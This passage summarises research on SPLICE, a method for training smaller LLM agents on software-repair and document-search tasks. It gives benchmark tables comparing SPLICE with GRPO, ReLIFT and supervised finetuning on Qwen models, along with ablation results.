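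In one task, the software crashed when writing an empty array. The failed attempt fixed the reported example and passed 471 existing tests, but the underlying function still tried to write empty blocks. The policy's success rates from the three alternatives were 0, 1/3 and 1. SPLICE dropped the first and gave the others weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research by document search. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

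| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 16.4% | 53.2% | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 15.9% | 20.2% | 58.4% | 46.2% |
| ReLIFT | 19.7% | 23.5% | 59.1% | 47.6% |
| Supervised finetuning, then GRPO | 24.4% | 26.7% | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| SPLICE | 25.7% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 50.7% |

With Qwen3-8B on software tasks, SPLICE beat GRPO alone by 9.8 points. Supervised finetuning on the larger model's successful attempts, followed by GRPO, beat GRPO alone by 8.5 points but took more time and more computation by the larger model than SPLICE. GRPO alone was the fastest method, and the team didn't test how much it would improve with the same total computing time.

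SPLICE also helped with the tasks the policy had originally failed. After training, the policy solved 18.9% of them in a single attempt, compared with 15.9% for ReLIFT and 8.1% for GRPO. ReLIFT's larger model found a successful attempt in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for SPLICE, but its complete solutions were less useful for training.

Two further tests suggest why. When the larger model also finished the tasks, success on SWE-bench Verified was about the same (26.2%), but that model had to take four times as many turns. Success fell to 22.3% when the policy also trained on the larger model's endings. Training on a single alternative, without checking whether the policy could finish the task from it, gave 21.2%.
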